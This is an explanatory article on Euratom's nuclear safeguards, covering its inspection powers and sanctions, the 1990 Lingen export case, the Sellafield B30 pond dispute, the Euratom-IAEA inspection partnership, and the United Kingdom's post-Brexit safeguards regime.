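Euratom's inspectors may go anywhere in the EU, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015) explains. A government can send its own officials with them, but they must not delay the inspection. If someone refuses entry, the Commission asks the President of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. The IAEA has no court that can order a plant to admit its inspectors.

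The Commission sets out the detailed accounting duties in a regulation, which the member governments must approve in the Council of the EU. It then adds "particular safeguard provisions" for individual plants. These resemble the IAEA's facility attachments, but Ozga points out that the Commission does not have to negotiate them.

The current regulation, Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974, replaced Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), a 2022 evaluation concluded that the old rules worked but were gradually becoming less effective as technology and the industry changed. The new rules relate an operator's reporting duties more closely to the strategic value of its material and provide for electronic declarations, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves revision of Euratom safeguarding regulation*. VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, lists twelve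 annexes of the old regulation that still apply until 16 October 2028.

### Use as declared

The IAEA looks for material in a state without nuclear weapons that has gone into explosives or to unknown purposes, while the Commission has to establish that nobody has diverted material from its "intended uses as declared by the users".

An undeclared change in the use of nuclear material breaches the Euratom treaty even if the new use is peaceful. If a company declared 500 kg of low-enriched uranium as power station fuel and then sold it to a research reactor without declaring the change, it would breach the treaty. The IAEA, once it had traced the uranium, would find poor records but no diversion, because the material was still in peaceful use. The treaty does not forbid nuclear weapons, however. Ozga describes how France insisted on keeping a weapons option during the negotiations, and Article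 84 leaves room for one.

The test applies whether or not a country may have nuclear weapons, so the Commission can apply it to civil material in France, and did so in the United Kingdom from 1973 until Britain left Euratom. In those countries the IAEA inspects only what it selects from a voluntary offer. Euratom has no authority over military uses of nuclear energy. The Court of Justice ruled in March 2006 that such uses fall outside the treaty when it dismissed a complaint about repairs at Gibraltar to HMS Tireless, a British nuclear submarine, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission (DG TREN) activities carried out during 2006* (2007).

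### The four sanctions

Article 83 gives the Commission four sanctions against an operator, in order of severity:

1. a warning
2. withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance
3. placing the company under outside administration for up to four months
4. taking away some or all of its nuclear material

The sanctions do not include fines. Withdrawing benefits affects only a company that receives some, and the Commission needs the government's agreement on who will run a company under administration. Under the treaty, an operator's appeal automatically suspends the sanction unless the Court of Justice orders immediate enforcement at the request of the Commission or a member state concerned. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) shows how this works in the case of a fuel plant at Lingen, in north-west Germany, that accidentally exported uranium.

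### An accidental export from Lingen

Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF) had made reactor fuel at Lingen since 1979 and regularly received uranium from its American parent company in Richland, Washington. On 8 May 1990 workers took one box of uranium pellets out of a pair of transport containers. They left the containers outside, near the store for empty ones, and forgot that three full boxes were still in them.

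Three days later another employee was preparing 72 empty containers for return to Richland. The employee noticed radioactivity labels on the forgotten pair, assumed they were out of date, and replaced them with labels marked "empty". A lorry took the containers to Luxembourg airport, and on 15 May they reached Richland, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium. The seals showed that nobody had removed any on the way. ANF informed the Commission the next day.

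The three boxes weighed about 147 kg and contained roughly 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifteenth of a significant quantity. The shipment was less than 0.2 effective kilograms, so the usual export rule would not have required advance notice. But in 1985 the Commission had set a stricter rule for Lingen, which required ANF to give advance notice even of exports below one effective kilogram.

The European Commission held a hearing in July and issued its *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) eleven weeks after the discovery. It accepted that nobody had intended a diversion, and the plant's inventory check had shown only minimal differences between the books and the physical stock. But the Commission blamed a series of careless mistakes, which nobody had caught because the company had no back-up checks. It thought the mistakes too serious for a warning and put the company under administration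 for four months, the longest period the treaty allows.

The administrators' task was limited to safeguards. They were to check the plant's internal rules, change them if necessary and supervise their use. To do this, they could see every document and give any instruction to managers or staff. The German government agreed to the appointments by letter on 15 August (European Commission, 1990), and the administrators took over on 21 August.

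ANF challenged the decision on 6 October, which legally suspended it while the administrators were still at work. The company argued that it had already introduced radiation checks on empty containers and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. It did not object to the administrators finishing their term. On 7 December, with two weeks of the administrators' four-month term left, the Court ordered immediate enforcement of the decision. The judges noted that ANF had received more than 350 consignments from Richland and returned the containers each time without such a mistake, but they held it against the company that it had not noticed the uranium was missing until someone in America told it.

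The order dealt only with enforcement. The Court gave its final judgment on ANF's challenge in January 1993, two years after the administrators left. If ANF had resisted from the start, the appeal could have taken up much of the intended period of administration.

### The B30 pond

The Commission faced a much harder problem at Sellafield, a large nuclear site on the coast of north-west England where the government-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) reprocessed spent fuel. Building B30, the First Generation Magnox Storage Pond, dates from 1959 and held fuel from both military and civil reactors, according to the journalist Stephen Castle. Euratom still had authority over the pond even though some of the fuel was military in origin, presumably because nobody was processing it for defence any longer.

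Magnox fuel is uranium metal in a magnesium alloy casing, which corrodes in water. Over the decades some of the fuel broke down and sank to the floor of the pond as sludge. Greenpeace's *B30 Main Points*, a summary of a draft Commission directive, gives BNFL's estimate that the pond contained about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, 400 kg of it in the sludge. That is more than 160 significant quantities, including 50 in the sludge.

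None of the usual methods of verification worked. Inspectors could not count the fuel because algae clouded the water in the open-air pond. Some of the fuel lay unidentified in metal skips, and nobody could weigh or sample the sludge properly. Radiation limited each person to less than an hour's work a day. BNFL could therefore offer only estimates, and a 10% error in the sludge figure would amount to 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities.

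Euratom inspectors first visited the pond in 1986. After each inspection they told BNFL that they could draw no satisfactory conclusion, and BNFL made several informal plans that it never carried out. Britain's nuclear safety inspectorate also complained in 2000 that the project had received "insufficient priority", and it issued an improvement notice the following year. By March 2003 BNFL had a ten-year plan to retrieve the material, but Euratom was not satisfied with how BNFL intended to measure it.

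On 30 March 2004 the Commission used Article 82 to issue a binding directive to the British government. According to its *Nuclear safeguards* (2004), the Commission had found breaches of the accounting rules and of the inspectors' right of access, and it wanted an action plan by 1 June. The environmental news site edie reported that the plan had to ensure that BNFL would account for all the material in the pond within a reasonable time and make it accessible to inspectors.

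The Commission was not satisfied with the British reply and announced on 3 September that it would take the UK to the Court of Justice. The Irish Times' *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield* reported that the energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, complained that the reply had "no clear timetable, no detail . . . no money". The British trade and industry department said there was no suggestion that anyone had diverted material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Sellafield EC versus UK*. A minister told Parliament that the government had still not received the detailed grounds for the action a week after the announcement (Hansard, 2004).

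The dispute seems never to have reached a judgment. In October 2005 an Irish minister told Ireland's parliament that it was still going on (Oireachtas, 2005). The British ambassador had assured the minister's department that safety and the environment would come first in the clean-up. This priority was reasonable but conflicted with what the Commission wanted. Inspectors needed the fuel lifted and measured quickly, but disturbing corroded fuel in an old open pond could endanger workers and release radioactivity.

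Sellafield was still emptying the pond two decades later. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* describes that year as the first in which the site was removing waste from all four of its oldest ponds and silos. In June 2025 the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British safety regulator, served an improvement notice over a release of toxic lead oxide at B30, and Sellafield has since complied, according to the regulator's *Sellafield addresses lead oxide release with improved safety measures* (2025). Britain had left Euratom by then, so the Commission lost its authority over the pond before Sellafield had emptied it.

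### The 2006 warning

While the dispute over B30 continued, the Commission took separate action over the accounts of the whole Sellafield site. On 15 February 2006 it issued a warning under Article 83 to British Nuclear Group Sellafield, the BNFL subsidiary that ran the site. The European Commission's published summary, *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006), criticised the accounting and reporting procedures, including those at THORP, a large reprocessing plant. The Commission did not find that anyone had lost or diverted nuclear material.

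A year earlier, nearly 30 kg of plutonium had been unaccounted for at Sellafield, but this did not directly prompt the warning, according to another report by edie. Thirty kilograms is almost four significant quantities. But for a site that separated 3 tonnes of plutonium a year, it would also equal the 1% uncertainty that the IAEA expects for reprocessing, so the figure alone is weak evidence of theft or bad accounting.

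At THORP, about 83,000 litres of dissolved spent fuel leaked from a pipe, and nobody noticed for eight months, according to *British Nuclear Group court case transcript and sentence*. Good accounts should reveal a loss of that kind much sooner. The Commission did not mention the leak in its published summary.

The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* reported that the company had four months to improve its procedures and another six to prove that the improvements worked. Instead, it went to the EU's Court of First Instance in April 2006. According to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), it claimed that the Commission was demanding quality standards beyond the existing safeguards rules and intruding on the work of national authorities. It also denied breaking the rules, called the measures disproportionate and complained that, unlike ANF, it had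 not received a hearing from the Commission.

The appeal suspended the warning, and the two sides then agreed to pause the court case and negotiate. They met regularly and settled on a programme of specific corrections, alongside the company's own wider improvement programme. Commission staff reviewed the company's final report and checked the results on site. On 3 August 2009 the Commission repealed the warning because the company had done what was necessary, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), the Polish edition of the official summary. The process took three and a half years instead of ten months.

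### Pressure on a state-owned company

The improvement in the accounts is the clearest success of Euratom's powers at Sellafield, because the Commission verified it on site. But the warning was suspended for most of that time, so it cannot have worked by legal force alone. The Commission had reserved the right to take further action, and the company risked losing in court. The company also had commercial reasons to settle, since an unresolved dispute about its nuclear accounts was unlikely to reassure buyers or customers. The Independent's *Nuclear firms fined £4m for safety lapses that led to radioactive leaks* reported that the government was preparing to privatise British Nuclear Group for an expected £300–500 million and that the company was bidding for decommissioning work.

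Unlike Euratom, British authorities could impose financial penalties. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that awarded the clean-up contracts, penalised the company £2 million after the THORP leak, and a criminal court fined it £500,000. Such penalties have a limited effect on a state-owned company because the money largely moves from one public account to another. They can still hurt managers if bonuses, contracts or a planned sale depend on the company's record.

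Euratom's heavier sanctions would not have helped much at B30. Administrators could have rewritten procedures, as at Lingen, but four months was far too short to empty the pond, and the Commission would have had to agree on whom to appoint with the government that owned the company. The Commission also could not realistically have taken away the plutonium, because nobody knew how to get it out safely. It was right to address its directive to the government, which controlled the money and could set the company's priorities. If the government delayed, though, the Commission could only go to court, which would not make the retrieval technically easier.

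It is hard to tell whether the directive speeded up the clean-up. BNFL already had a retrieval plan in 2003, and the British safety inspectorate had been pressing for action before that. The Commission had waited 18 years after its inspectors' first visit before using its strongest power against a government. In *EC forces BNFL to clean up dangerous waste*, Greenpeace accused the Commission of repeatedly telling the European Parliament and the Council during those years that the situation at Sellafield was fine.

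The Commission's general statements about safeguards remained confident after the directive, and in its report for 2006 it was satisfied that nobody in the member states had diverted nuclear material from its declared use. Yet according to Greenpeace's summary of the draft directive, Euratom had been unable to confirm this for B30. The radiation and the state of the fuel made a secret removal unlikely, so it was reasonable to think that the plutonium was still there. But nobody had measured how much the pond contained, and the Commission should have made an explicit exception for it.

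## How Euratom and the IAEA came to share inspections

The Commission dealt with Sellafield mostly on its own, because Britain was a nuclear-weapon state and the IAEA inspected only what it selected from the country's voluntary offer. In West Germany, Belgium and the other members without nuclear weapons, both inspectorates had to check the same material. They took almost twenty years to find a way to do this without wasting much of the IAEA's time.

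### Why Euratom kept its inspectors

Euratom's inspectorate is older than the NPT. In 1958 the US State Department agreed to let Euratom itself verify how its members used American nuclear supplies. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General, tried and failed to get this decision reversed. According to the European Commission, a regulation has required operators to report to it since 1959.

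When five Euratom members later signed the NPT as states without nuclear weapons, they required that the Community be a party to their safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They also required that the agreement not affect the rights and obligations of the Community or the five states.

The reason was partly legal. These countries had given Euratom's institutions powers that applied directly in national law, and the Commission would still have to check that operators used material as declared, whatever the IAEA did. France probably mattered too, because it belonged to Euratom but stayed out of the NPT until 1992. If Euratom had left inspections in the other members to the IAEA, French and German competitors would have had different inspectors and rules.

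Seven states, Euratom and the IAEA signed the agreement on 5 April 1973. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), better known as INFCIRC/193, contains the agreement and a protocol on cooperation. The agreement follows the INFCIRC/153 template, including the IAEA's duty to make independent measurements, but gives Euratom most of the tasks that the template assigns to the state. In some respects the member states count as one country. For instance, the IAEA's right to check material before export does not apply to shipments between them.

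### What the protocol let the IAEA do

Suppose the fuel plant from the earlier examples is in Belgium. Its operator reports to the Commission, which keeps central accounts and sends monthly inventory change reports to the IAEA. Before an inspection, the Commission tells the IAEA the number, type and contents of the items to be inspected. The IAEA uses this information to decide whether to attend.

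Under the protocol, an IAEA inspector who attends normally watches the Commission's team weigh and sample the drums, if that is enough for the IAEA's purposes. The inspector can do other work if the Subsidiary Arrangements provide for it. Otherwise, the inspector can do it only if it is essential and urgent, the IAEA cannot achieve its purpose without it, and the need was unforeseeable. Afterwards the Commission gives the IAEA its working papers. For inspections that the IAEA did not attend, the Commission sends only a report.

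The rule on samples was less sensible. The IAEA normally had to take its samples from the same randomly chosen batches as Euratom, unless separate sampling would keep its own effort down. Comparing two laboratories' results for the same batch can reveal a badly calibrated instrument, but the IAEA learns nothing from it about the batches Euratom did not pick. This is why fresh checks were worth more than repeated ones in the earlier example of a store with 100 items.

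The protocol also limited the IAEA's inspection effort. The two bodies agreed on an estimate of the person-days needed at each plant, and in normal conditions the IAEA could not exceed this estimate. The limit applied only while the Commission kept reporting and carried out its agreed share of the inspections.

A Liaison Committee of representatives from both bodies supervises these arrangements. It meets at least once a year to review how well they work, and more often at a lower level to discuss individual plants, for example when a plant's throughput rises and the agreed person-days no longer fit. If the IAEA thinks the Commission has not met the conditions for the limit, the committee must meet as soon as possible, but it can only propose a solution. Unresolved disputes can go to five arbitrators, whose decision is binding. The arbitrators cannot review a finding by the IAEA's Board of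 Governors that the agency is unable to verify that no material has been diverted.

### Observation and joint teams

The two inspectorates applied the protocol in two ways, depending on the type of plant. Under the "observation regime", Euratom's inspectors carried out inspections while the IAEA's watched. In "joint teams", they inspected together. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, both managers in the IAEA's safeguards department, described the results in *Safeguards in the European Union* in 1995.

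In 1990–91 the IAEA spent about 3,000 person-days a year on inspections in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states. About half of that went to three plants: 450 person-days at a uranium fuel plant under the observation regime, and about 650 and 410 at two mixed-oxide fuel plants with joint teams. The figure of 450 is high for a plant handling low-enriched uranium. The fuel plant in the earlier examples handles 50 tonnes a year and has a ceiling of 132 person-days. Under the same formula, a plant would have to handle about 550 tonnes a year to reach a ceiling of 450.

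The laboratories also duplicated work. The IAEA took more than 300 samples in these countries in 1990. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assumed that Euratom took at least as many, and concluded that the two bodies had analysed more than 600 samples when about half would have been enough. They do not seem to have counted Euratom's samples, but the protocol's sampling rule makes the estimate plausible. The two bodies were also each developing a video surveillance system, although they had agreed in 1981 to cooperate on surveillance research, according to *Main features of the Euratom-IAEA safeguards R and D cooperation programme*.

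The protocol created more unnecessary work for the IAEA, although it was meant to reduce it. Observation saved little labour because an inspector uses a person-day whether watching or measuring. The IAEA also inspected at the same time as Euratom, so its inspectors had to follow Euratom's timetable, and Euratom kept inspectors in some plants continuously. A joint review in 1991 found that the IAEA was inspecting far more intensively in Euratom's member states than elsewhere.

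### The New Partnership Approach

In September 1991 the Liaison Committee set up a working group, which recommended that the two bodies abandon both regimes. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels.

The two inspectorates would now plan inspections together and use the same procedures and instruments. Under the principle of "one job, one person", a single inspector from either body would do each task, and quality control would allow the other body to use the result. The two bodies would share laboratories, so one sample could serve both, and would develop equipment and train inspectors together. Wherever possible, cameras and automatic instruments would replace inspectors.

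At the Board of Governors in June 1992, Blix answered the obvious objection that the IAEA was handing the inspection of Europe over to Europeans. He assumed that the IAEA's members would accept a genuine partnership, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". In a partnership, he said, the IAEA had to have access to all the information it needed, draw independent conclusions and meet its own safeguards goals. By this standard, a Euratom inspector may weigh the material if the IAEA has its own grounds for trusting the reading.

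In November 1993 a British minister told Parliament that negotiations on the new approach were still under way (Hansard, 1993). Euratom and the IAEA worked out separate arrangements for each type of plant, and in 1995 the approach still did not cover some types.

Light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, illustrate this division of labour. At those that use no mixed-oxide fuel, the inspectorates planned one check of the physical inventory each year and three shorter inspections in between, with extra visits when spent fuel leaves the site. One inspector from either body can carry out a short inspection. The approach covered 40 such reactors, which would need 120 short inspections a year. If the inspectorates divided these equally, each would make 60 fewer visits a year.

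### How much the partnership saved

By 1995 the IAEA's effort in these states had fallen from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200. But two large plants had shut down in the meantime, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not say how much of the reduction the shutdowns explain. Their figures for three other plants give a partial answer.

| Plant | Person-days a year, old regimes | Person-days a year, new approach | Reduction |
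|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | 385 |
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | 650 | 330 | 320 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | 410 | 290 | 120 |

The three reductions add up to 825 person-days, a little under half of the overall fall of 1,800. The remaining 975 must come from the closures and from changes at other sites, in unknown proportions. Even the figure of 825 overstates the effect of the partnership, because the first mixed-oxide plant was not fully operating and the inspectorates had abandoned a labour-intensive scheme there for following each mix of powder through the plant. The other two plants, with a combined reduction of 505 person-days, provide the best evidence of that effect.

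At the German plant, most of the saving seems to have come from fewer visits. The IAEA made mainly the visits that its own criteria required, and sent only one inspector to each visit between the annual inventories. Sixty-five person-days would cover, for example, five such five-day visits and a ten-day inventory check by four inspectors. The IAEA could have made much of this saving without a partner, by no longer following Euratom's timetable.

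In its own assessment five years after the agreement, Euratom also found that the old regimes had wasted the IAEA's resources. It added that joint teams had often divided up jobs informally before 1992, so "one job, one person" partly made an existing practice official.

None of these figures measures how likely inspectors were to notice a diversion. Thorstensen and Chitumbo say the IAEA still carried out every activity its criteria required and used some of the time saved for safeguards in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. If the old inspections were redundant, moving inspectors there made the IAEA's work more effective overall.

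### What the IAEA still sees for itself

When a Euratom inspector visits a reactor alone, the IAEA gets its own evidence mostly from surveillance cameras, which Euratom may install and remove. The cameras are in sealed units with devices that show their location, so the IAEA can check that each one was in the right place. Staff of both bodies then review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

This is a reasonable way to authenticate shared equipment if the seals and location devices work. In 1995 engineers were still developing a device to reveal tampering with one of the surveillance systems. The IAEA should not have relied on recordings from that system alone until the device was ready.

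At a fuel plant, the two inspectorates can divide the measurements. In the earlier example of a store with 100 items, suppose ten are falsified and the inspectorates draw a random sample of 20. If each inspectorate measures ten of these, and there is a 10% chance that Euratom's inspectors conceal whatever they find, the chance of detection is 88.1%. If both inspectorates measured all 20 items, it would be 90.5%. Dividing the sample therefore halves the number of measurements and lowers the chance of detection by only 2.4 percentage points.

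Sharing the measurements reduces the chance of detection much more if Euratom is assumed to be certain to conceal a diversion. With only its own ten measurements to rely on, the IAEA would find a falsified item 67.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% if it measured all 20. The IAEA also has to pick its ten items from the sample at random, because if Euratom's inspectors could choose, they could keep the falsified items for themselves.

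Quality control could recover some of this loss if IAEA inspectors repeated a few of Euratom's measurements without warning. Thorstensen and Chitumbo mention quality control several times but never say how many measurements the inspectors repeat. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how close the arrangement comes to the delegation that Blix ruled out.

The IAEA gained another source of evidence on 30 April 2004, when the Additional Protocols for the EU's members entered into force and gave it the right to visit more places at short notice. According to the European Commission's *Summary of the activities carried out during 2004 and 2005* (2006), the IAEA first used this right in Helsinki that December, and in 2005 it made such visits in almost all the countries covered by INFCIRC/193. A Commission inspector was present in Helsinki, but the IAEA could see the place for itself.

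The IAEA continued to depend heavily on the Commission for written declarations. The Commission reported on nuclear material for all the members. For ten of the 13 non-nuclear-weapon states then covered, it also compiled the wider declarations that the Additional Protocol requires, although those governments remained responsible for their accuracy. Austria, Finland and Sweden sent theirs directly to the IAEA.

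### The dispute over audits

On the day the Additional Protocols entered into force, the Commission adopted a new approach to its own inspections. It wanted to inspect at different intervals and to audit operators' accounting systems. An inspector weighs a drum to check the recorded figure, whereas an auditor asks who calibrates the scale, who checks the entries and how the company handles mistakes. The Commission discussed the plan with eight governments and with large operators in 2005, while the IAEA, its partner in many of the inspections, was only "kept informed".

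The open argument was mostly between the Commission and the companies it wanted to audit. ESARDA (2010), the bulletin of a European safeguards research association, published a working group's conclusions about these audits. Operators feared that auditors would demand sensitive information, such as details of their measurement methods. They also pointed out that an audit takes more preparation than an ordinary inspection. The group thought that both sides would benefit only if audits replaced some inspections. Its members could not agree unanimously on the final report.

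The Commission settled on four main uses for audits:

- assessing the measurement systems of plants that handle loose material, such as powder
- investigating shortcomings in an operator's accounting system
- assessing plants that are new to Euratom safeguards
- checking plants where inspectors can measure little of the material

Other audits would be voluntary, and the Commission had a good case for them. The working group reported that even companies with certified quality management did not always apply it fully to their nuclear accounts. At Lingen, an audit might have revealed the lack of back-up checks before three boxes of uranium left for America. At the B30 pond, auditors could have assessed how BNFL made its estimates, but they could not have established how much plutonium was there.

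The IAEA had more to lose from a switch to audits. If Euratom measured less, it would have fewer results to share. The 1973 protocol also limited the IAEA's effort on the condition that Euratom carried out its agreed inspections, so a large enough reduction would have reopened negotiations. The IAEA could not easily conduct audits itself, either. Rezniczek, a German safeguards consultant, pointed out in ESARDA's bulletin that the IAEA does not supervise operators' accounting systems and would need the consent of the state and the operator even to take part in a full audit.

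Rezniczek still thought that the IAEA should attend the audits as an observer, because learning how the operator and the Commission worked would help it evaluate the state. But he conceded that nobody could quantify how much such knowledge adds to a safeguards conclusion. It would add least when the government itself was under suspicion, since a plant can falsify its accounts on government orders and still have impeccable written procedures. Audits are therefore more useful to Euratom, which supervises companies, than to the IAEA, which checks on governments.

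### The partnership since 2010

Since 1 January 2010 the IAEA has applied integrated safeguards, which it had already introduced in Japan, in all EU states without nuclear weapons. World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal* reported that Andris Piebalgs, then the EU's energy commissioner, promised checks that would be "less prescriptive, more customised". The IAEA and Euratom rewrote their partnership arrangements for each type of plant to suit integrated safeguards. Rezniczek was unimpressed by the early results, writing in 2010 that it was hard to see from the outside that the IAEA's effort varied with its level of confidence in each state.

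In 2016 Euratom had 130 inspectors who checked material on site, and they carried out more than half of their inspections with the IAEA, according to slides by the European Commission (2017). The two bodies still followed "one job, one person" and shared results, equipment and training. Euratom drew its own conclusion each year for every material balance area. It presumably made many of its separate inspections in the two nuclear-weapon states, France and Britain.

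The three-way agreement remained the basis of this cooperation in 2026. The Euratom regulation that took effect in July 2025 mainly concerns operators, but its new rules on "safeguards-by-design" could help both inspectorates. According to the European Commission, companies must take inspection into account when they plan a new plant, a major modification or decommissioning for certain complex installations. Automatic instruments are easier to install in a plant designed for them, and they can save a great deal of labour. In 1995, the inspectorates expected such equipment at the second mixed-oxide plant to let them replace continuous presence with four or five days a month and cut the IAEA's effort to 150 person-days a year.

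## The United Kingdom's replacement of Euratom safeguards

On 29 March 2017, Prime Minister Theresa May gave notice that the United Kingdom would leave Euratom as well as the EU. *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019) cites Silke Goldberg, a specialist in European and nuclear law, who viewed leaving Euratom as a political decision, not a legal necessity. Euratom is a separate legal body, but remaining a member would have meant accepting the jurisdiction of institutions outside Britain.

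Euratom had carried out most safeguards work in Britain since 1973. The government had until the Brexit transition period ended, at the end of 2020, to replace Euratom's safeguards with a national system.

### What Britain had to build

| What Euratom had supplied | British replacement |
|---|---|
| Legal powers over operators | Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 and regulations made in 2019 |
| Inspectors | New recruits at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) |
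| Accounting database | Safeguards Information Management and Reporting System (SIMRS) |
| Equipment on British sites | The same equipment, transferred to British ownership |
| Reporting under a three-way agreement with the IAEA | A two-way agreement and Additional Protocol |
| Cooperation agreements with supplier countries | New British agreements |

Obtaining equipment was perhaps the easiest part of replacing Euratom safeguards. Under the draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018, Britain would take over Euratom's safeguards equipment at British sites and reimburse the EU for it. ONR, which already regulated nuclear safety and security, had to recruit and train inspectors and set up the database. In 2018 the government advanced ONR £4.63 million for these preparations.

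Britain also needed new nuclear trade agreements. Countries that export nuclear material and technology want assurances about how they will be used, and Britain had relied on Euratom's agreements to provide those assurances. The government gave priority to the United States, Australia, Canada and Japan. It signed the American agreement first, in May 2018, because ratification would take longest in the United States. By 2025 Britain also had a cooperation agreement with Euratom.

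Britain and the IAEA signed their new safeguards agreement in June 2018. It entered into force at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020, when the three-way agreement with Euratom ended, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (INFCIRC/951, 2021). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) became Britain's safeguards authority at the same time.

### The new domestic rules

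The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 allows ministers to make regulations to ensure that the nuclear material, facilities and equipment they cover "are only available for use for civil activities". This purpose is narrower than Euratom's, which is to check that material is used as declared. An undeclared switch from one civil use to another would be contrary to Euratom's purpose but not to the Act's.

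*The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) require operators to keep operating and accounting records and to notify ONR of exports and imports. Operators must also report stock changes every month, and send a material balance report and a physical inventory list every year. Much of this came from Euratom, including the forms operators use to describe the design of their plants.

The main new duty was to write an accountancy and control plan, which sets out how a site measures, tracks and records its material. ONR judges whether the plan suits the site, rather than prescribing each step. Universities, research centres and small businesses with little material can apply for lighter reporting.

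ONR can also impose "particular safeguard provisions" on a plant, as the European Commission could, but it had not done so by 2023. Because of a drafting oversight, ignoring such provisions was not an offence until the government amended the regulations in 2026. According to a transcript in Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), a member of the House of Lords asked why the gap had lasted seven years. The minister replied that closing it required a statutory instrument, but this does not explain the delay.

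### The IAEA's minimum and Euratom's standard

INFCIRC/951 is a voluntary offer agreement, so the IAEA inspects only the civil facilities it designates from a list Britain provides. Britain can remove a facility from the list, or withdraw material from safeguards, for national security reasons if it notifies the IAEA in advance.

Britain must still run an accounting system for all material covered by the agreement, including material at sites the IAEA does not inspect. The agreement leaves the government considerable freedom in how it inspects those sites.

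The government promised more than this minimum. The draft withdrawal agreement called for a system with "equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to Euratom's, and the government made equivalence a separate aim of the 2019 regulations.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023) examined both aims. It found good evidence that the UK was meeting its obligations to the IAEA, since the agency had been able to draw safeguards conclusions for the country in 2021 and 2022.

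The evidence on equivalence was much weaker. DESNZ sent a questionnaire to the main operators and their regulator, ONR, and reported that 55% of respondents thought the regulations "moderately successful" in matching Euratom and 33% "very successful". These percentages are consistent with only nine replies, five in the first group and three in the second. Neither ONR nor the operators were disinterested. The review did not compare how often inspectors visited, what they measured or which errors they found before and after the change, which would have been a better test.

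In June 2026, a speaker in a House of Commons committee welcomed the review's finding that the new regime had succeeded in "equalling" the old one, according to Westminster Brief. The review itself concluded that the regulations had been "broadly successful" in meeting their aims.

### Inspections and reports in 2025

ONR oversees 67 material balance areas and more than 130 smaller holders of nuclear material. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* gives these results for the year:

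| Activity | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ONR inspections on site | 20 | 18 needed no formal action, 2 revealed gaps in compliance |
| ONR assessments of plant design information | 3 | All adequate |
| ONR assessments of accountancy and control plans | 2 | Both revealed gaps in compliance |
| ONR assessments of smaller holders | 6 | All adequate |
| IAEA inspections | 31, at four facilities on two sites | No significant issues with ONR's assistance |

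The IAEA therefore inspected four facilities more often than ONR inspected the whole country. An inspection may take one day or several, so these counts do not measure how much work each body did. But if each of ONR's 20 inspections had covered a different material balance area, ONR would have reached less than a third of the country's 67 areas.

ONR's inspectors check, for example, whether an operator's records support its reports, whether it takes regular inventories and whether its measurement systems suit the plant. The annual report does not describe ONR inspectors weighing containers or taking samples themselves. ONR's approach resembles the audits that caused arguments within Euratom, and is similarly weak at detecting false accounts that are kept in good order.

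ONR sought improvements wherever it found gaps, and was satisfied that the operators were making them. It reported no prosecutions. In both assessments, ONR found problems with the accountancy and control plans, a part of the regime that Britain had designed for itself, but two assessments are too few to judge such plans in general.

During the year, ONR sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports containing about 500,000 lines of data, and met its deadlines. These reports did not fully match the records at British sites, which ONR attributed to converting domestic reports into the IAEA's format. The differences may be harmless, but inspectors compare records with reports to find errors or missing material, so they first have to work out which differences come from the conversion.

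ONR released a sixth version of SIMRS, the database behind these reports, in 2025/26, but did not finish transferring support for it to its IT department as planned, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). ONR now expected to complete the transfer by the end of September 2026.

ONR's safeguards report for 2025 gives no figures for material unaccounted for (MUF), safeguards staff or spending. An outsider cannot tell from the report alone whether Sellafield's accounts have improved since the Commission lifted its 2006 warning. The IAEA calculates MUF at the facilities it has designated, but its agreement with Britain severely restricts what it can publish.

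In 2025 the government proposed abolishing ONR's duty to produce a separate annual safeguards report, because the Chief Nuclear Inspector's general report covers similar information (UK government's *Proposed changes to the Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2025)). It confirmed in April 2026 that it would go ahead. Unless the general report includes the same detail, the public will know less about a system that the UK now inspects itself.

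### Who pays

Before Britain left Euratom, the government estimated that the new regime's costs would exceed its benefits by £63 million over ten years, in 2017 prices. It expected businesses to bear only £1.3 million in direct costs, in 2014 prices.

The second estimate was probably too low. Most of the organisations that gave DESNZ a figure in 2023 said they had spent between £400,000 and £900,000 in two and a half years. Four organisations that each spent £400,000 would together have spent £1.6 million. Some answers may have included ONR's fees, which the original estimate left out. The government funded the regime for its first 15 months, but since April 2022 ONR has recovered most of its costs from operators.

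No respondent named an economic benefit to their own organisation, which is unsurprising because the main benefit was keeping the trade they already had. Two-thirds thought the regulations had been "very successful" in preserving confidence in British nuclear trade.

### Rules for British sites

A single national regulator has some advantages. ONR carries out some safeguards inspections jointly with its safety and security inspectors, which saves operators separate visits. It can also weigh different risks together, for example at Sellafield's B30 pond, where the demands of safety and accounting compete.

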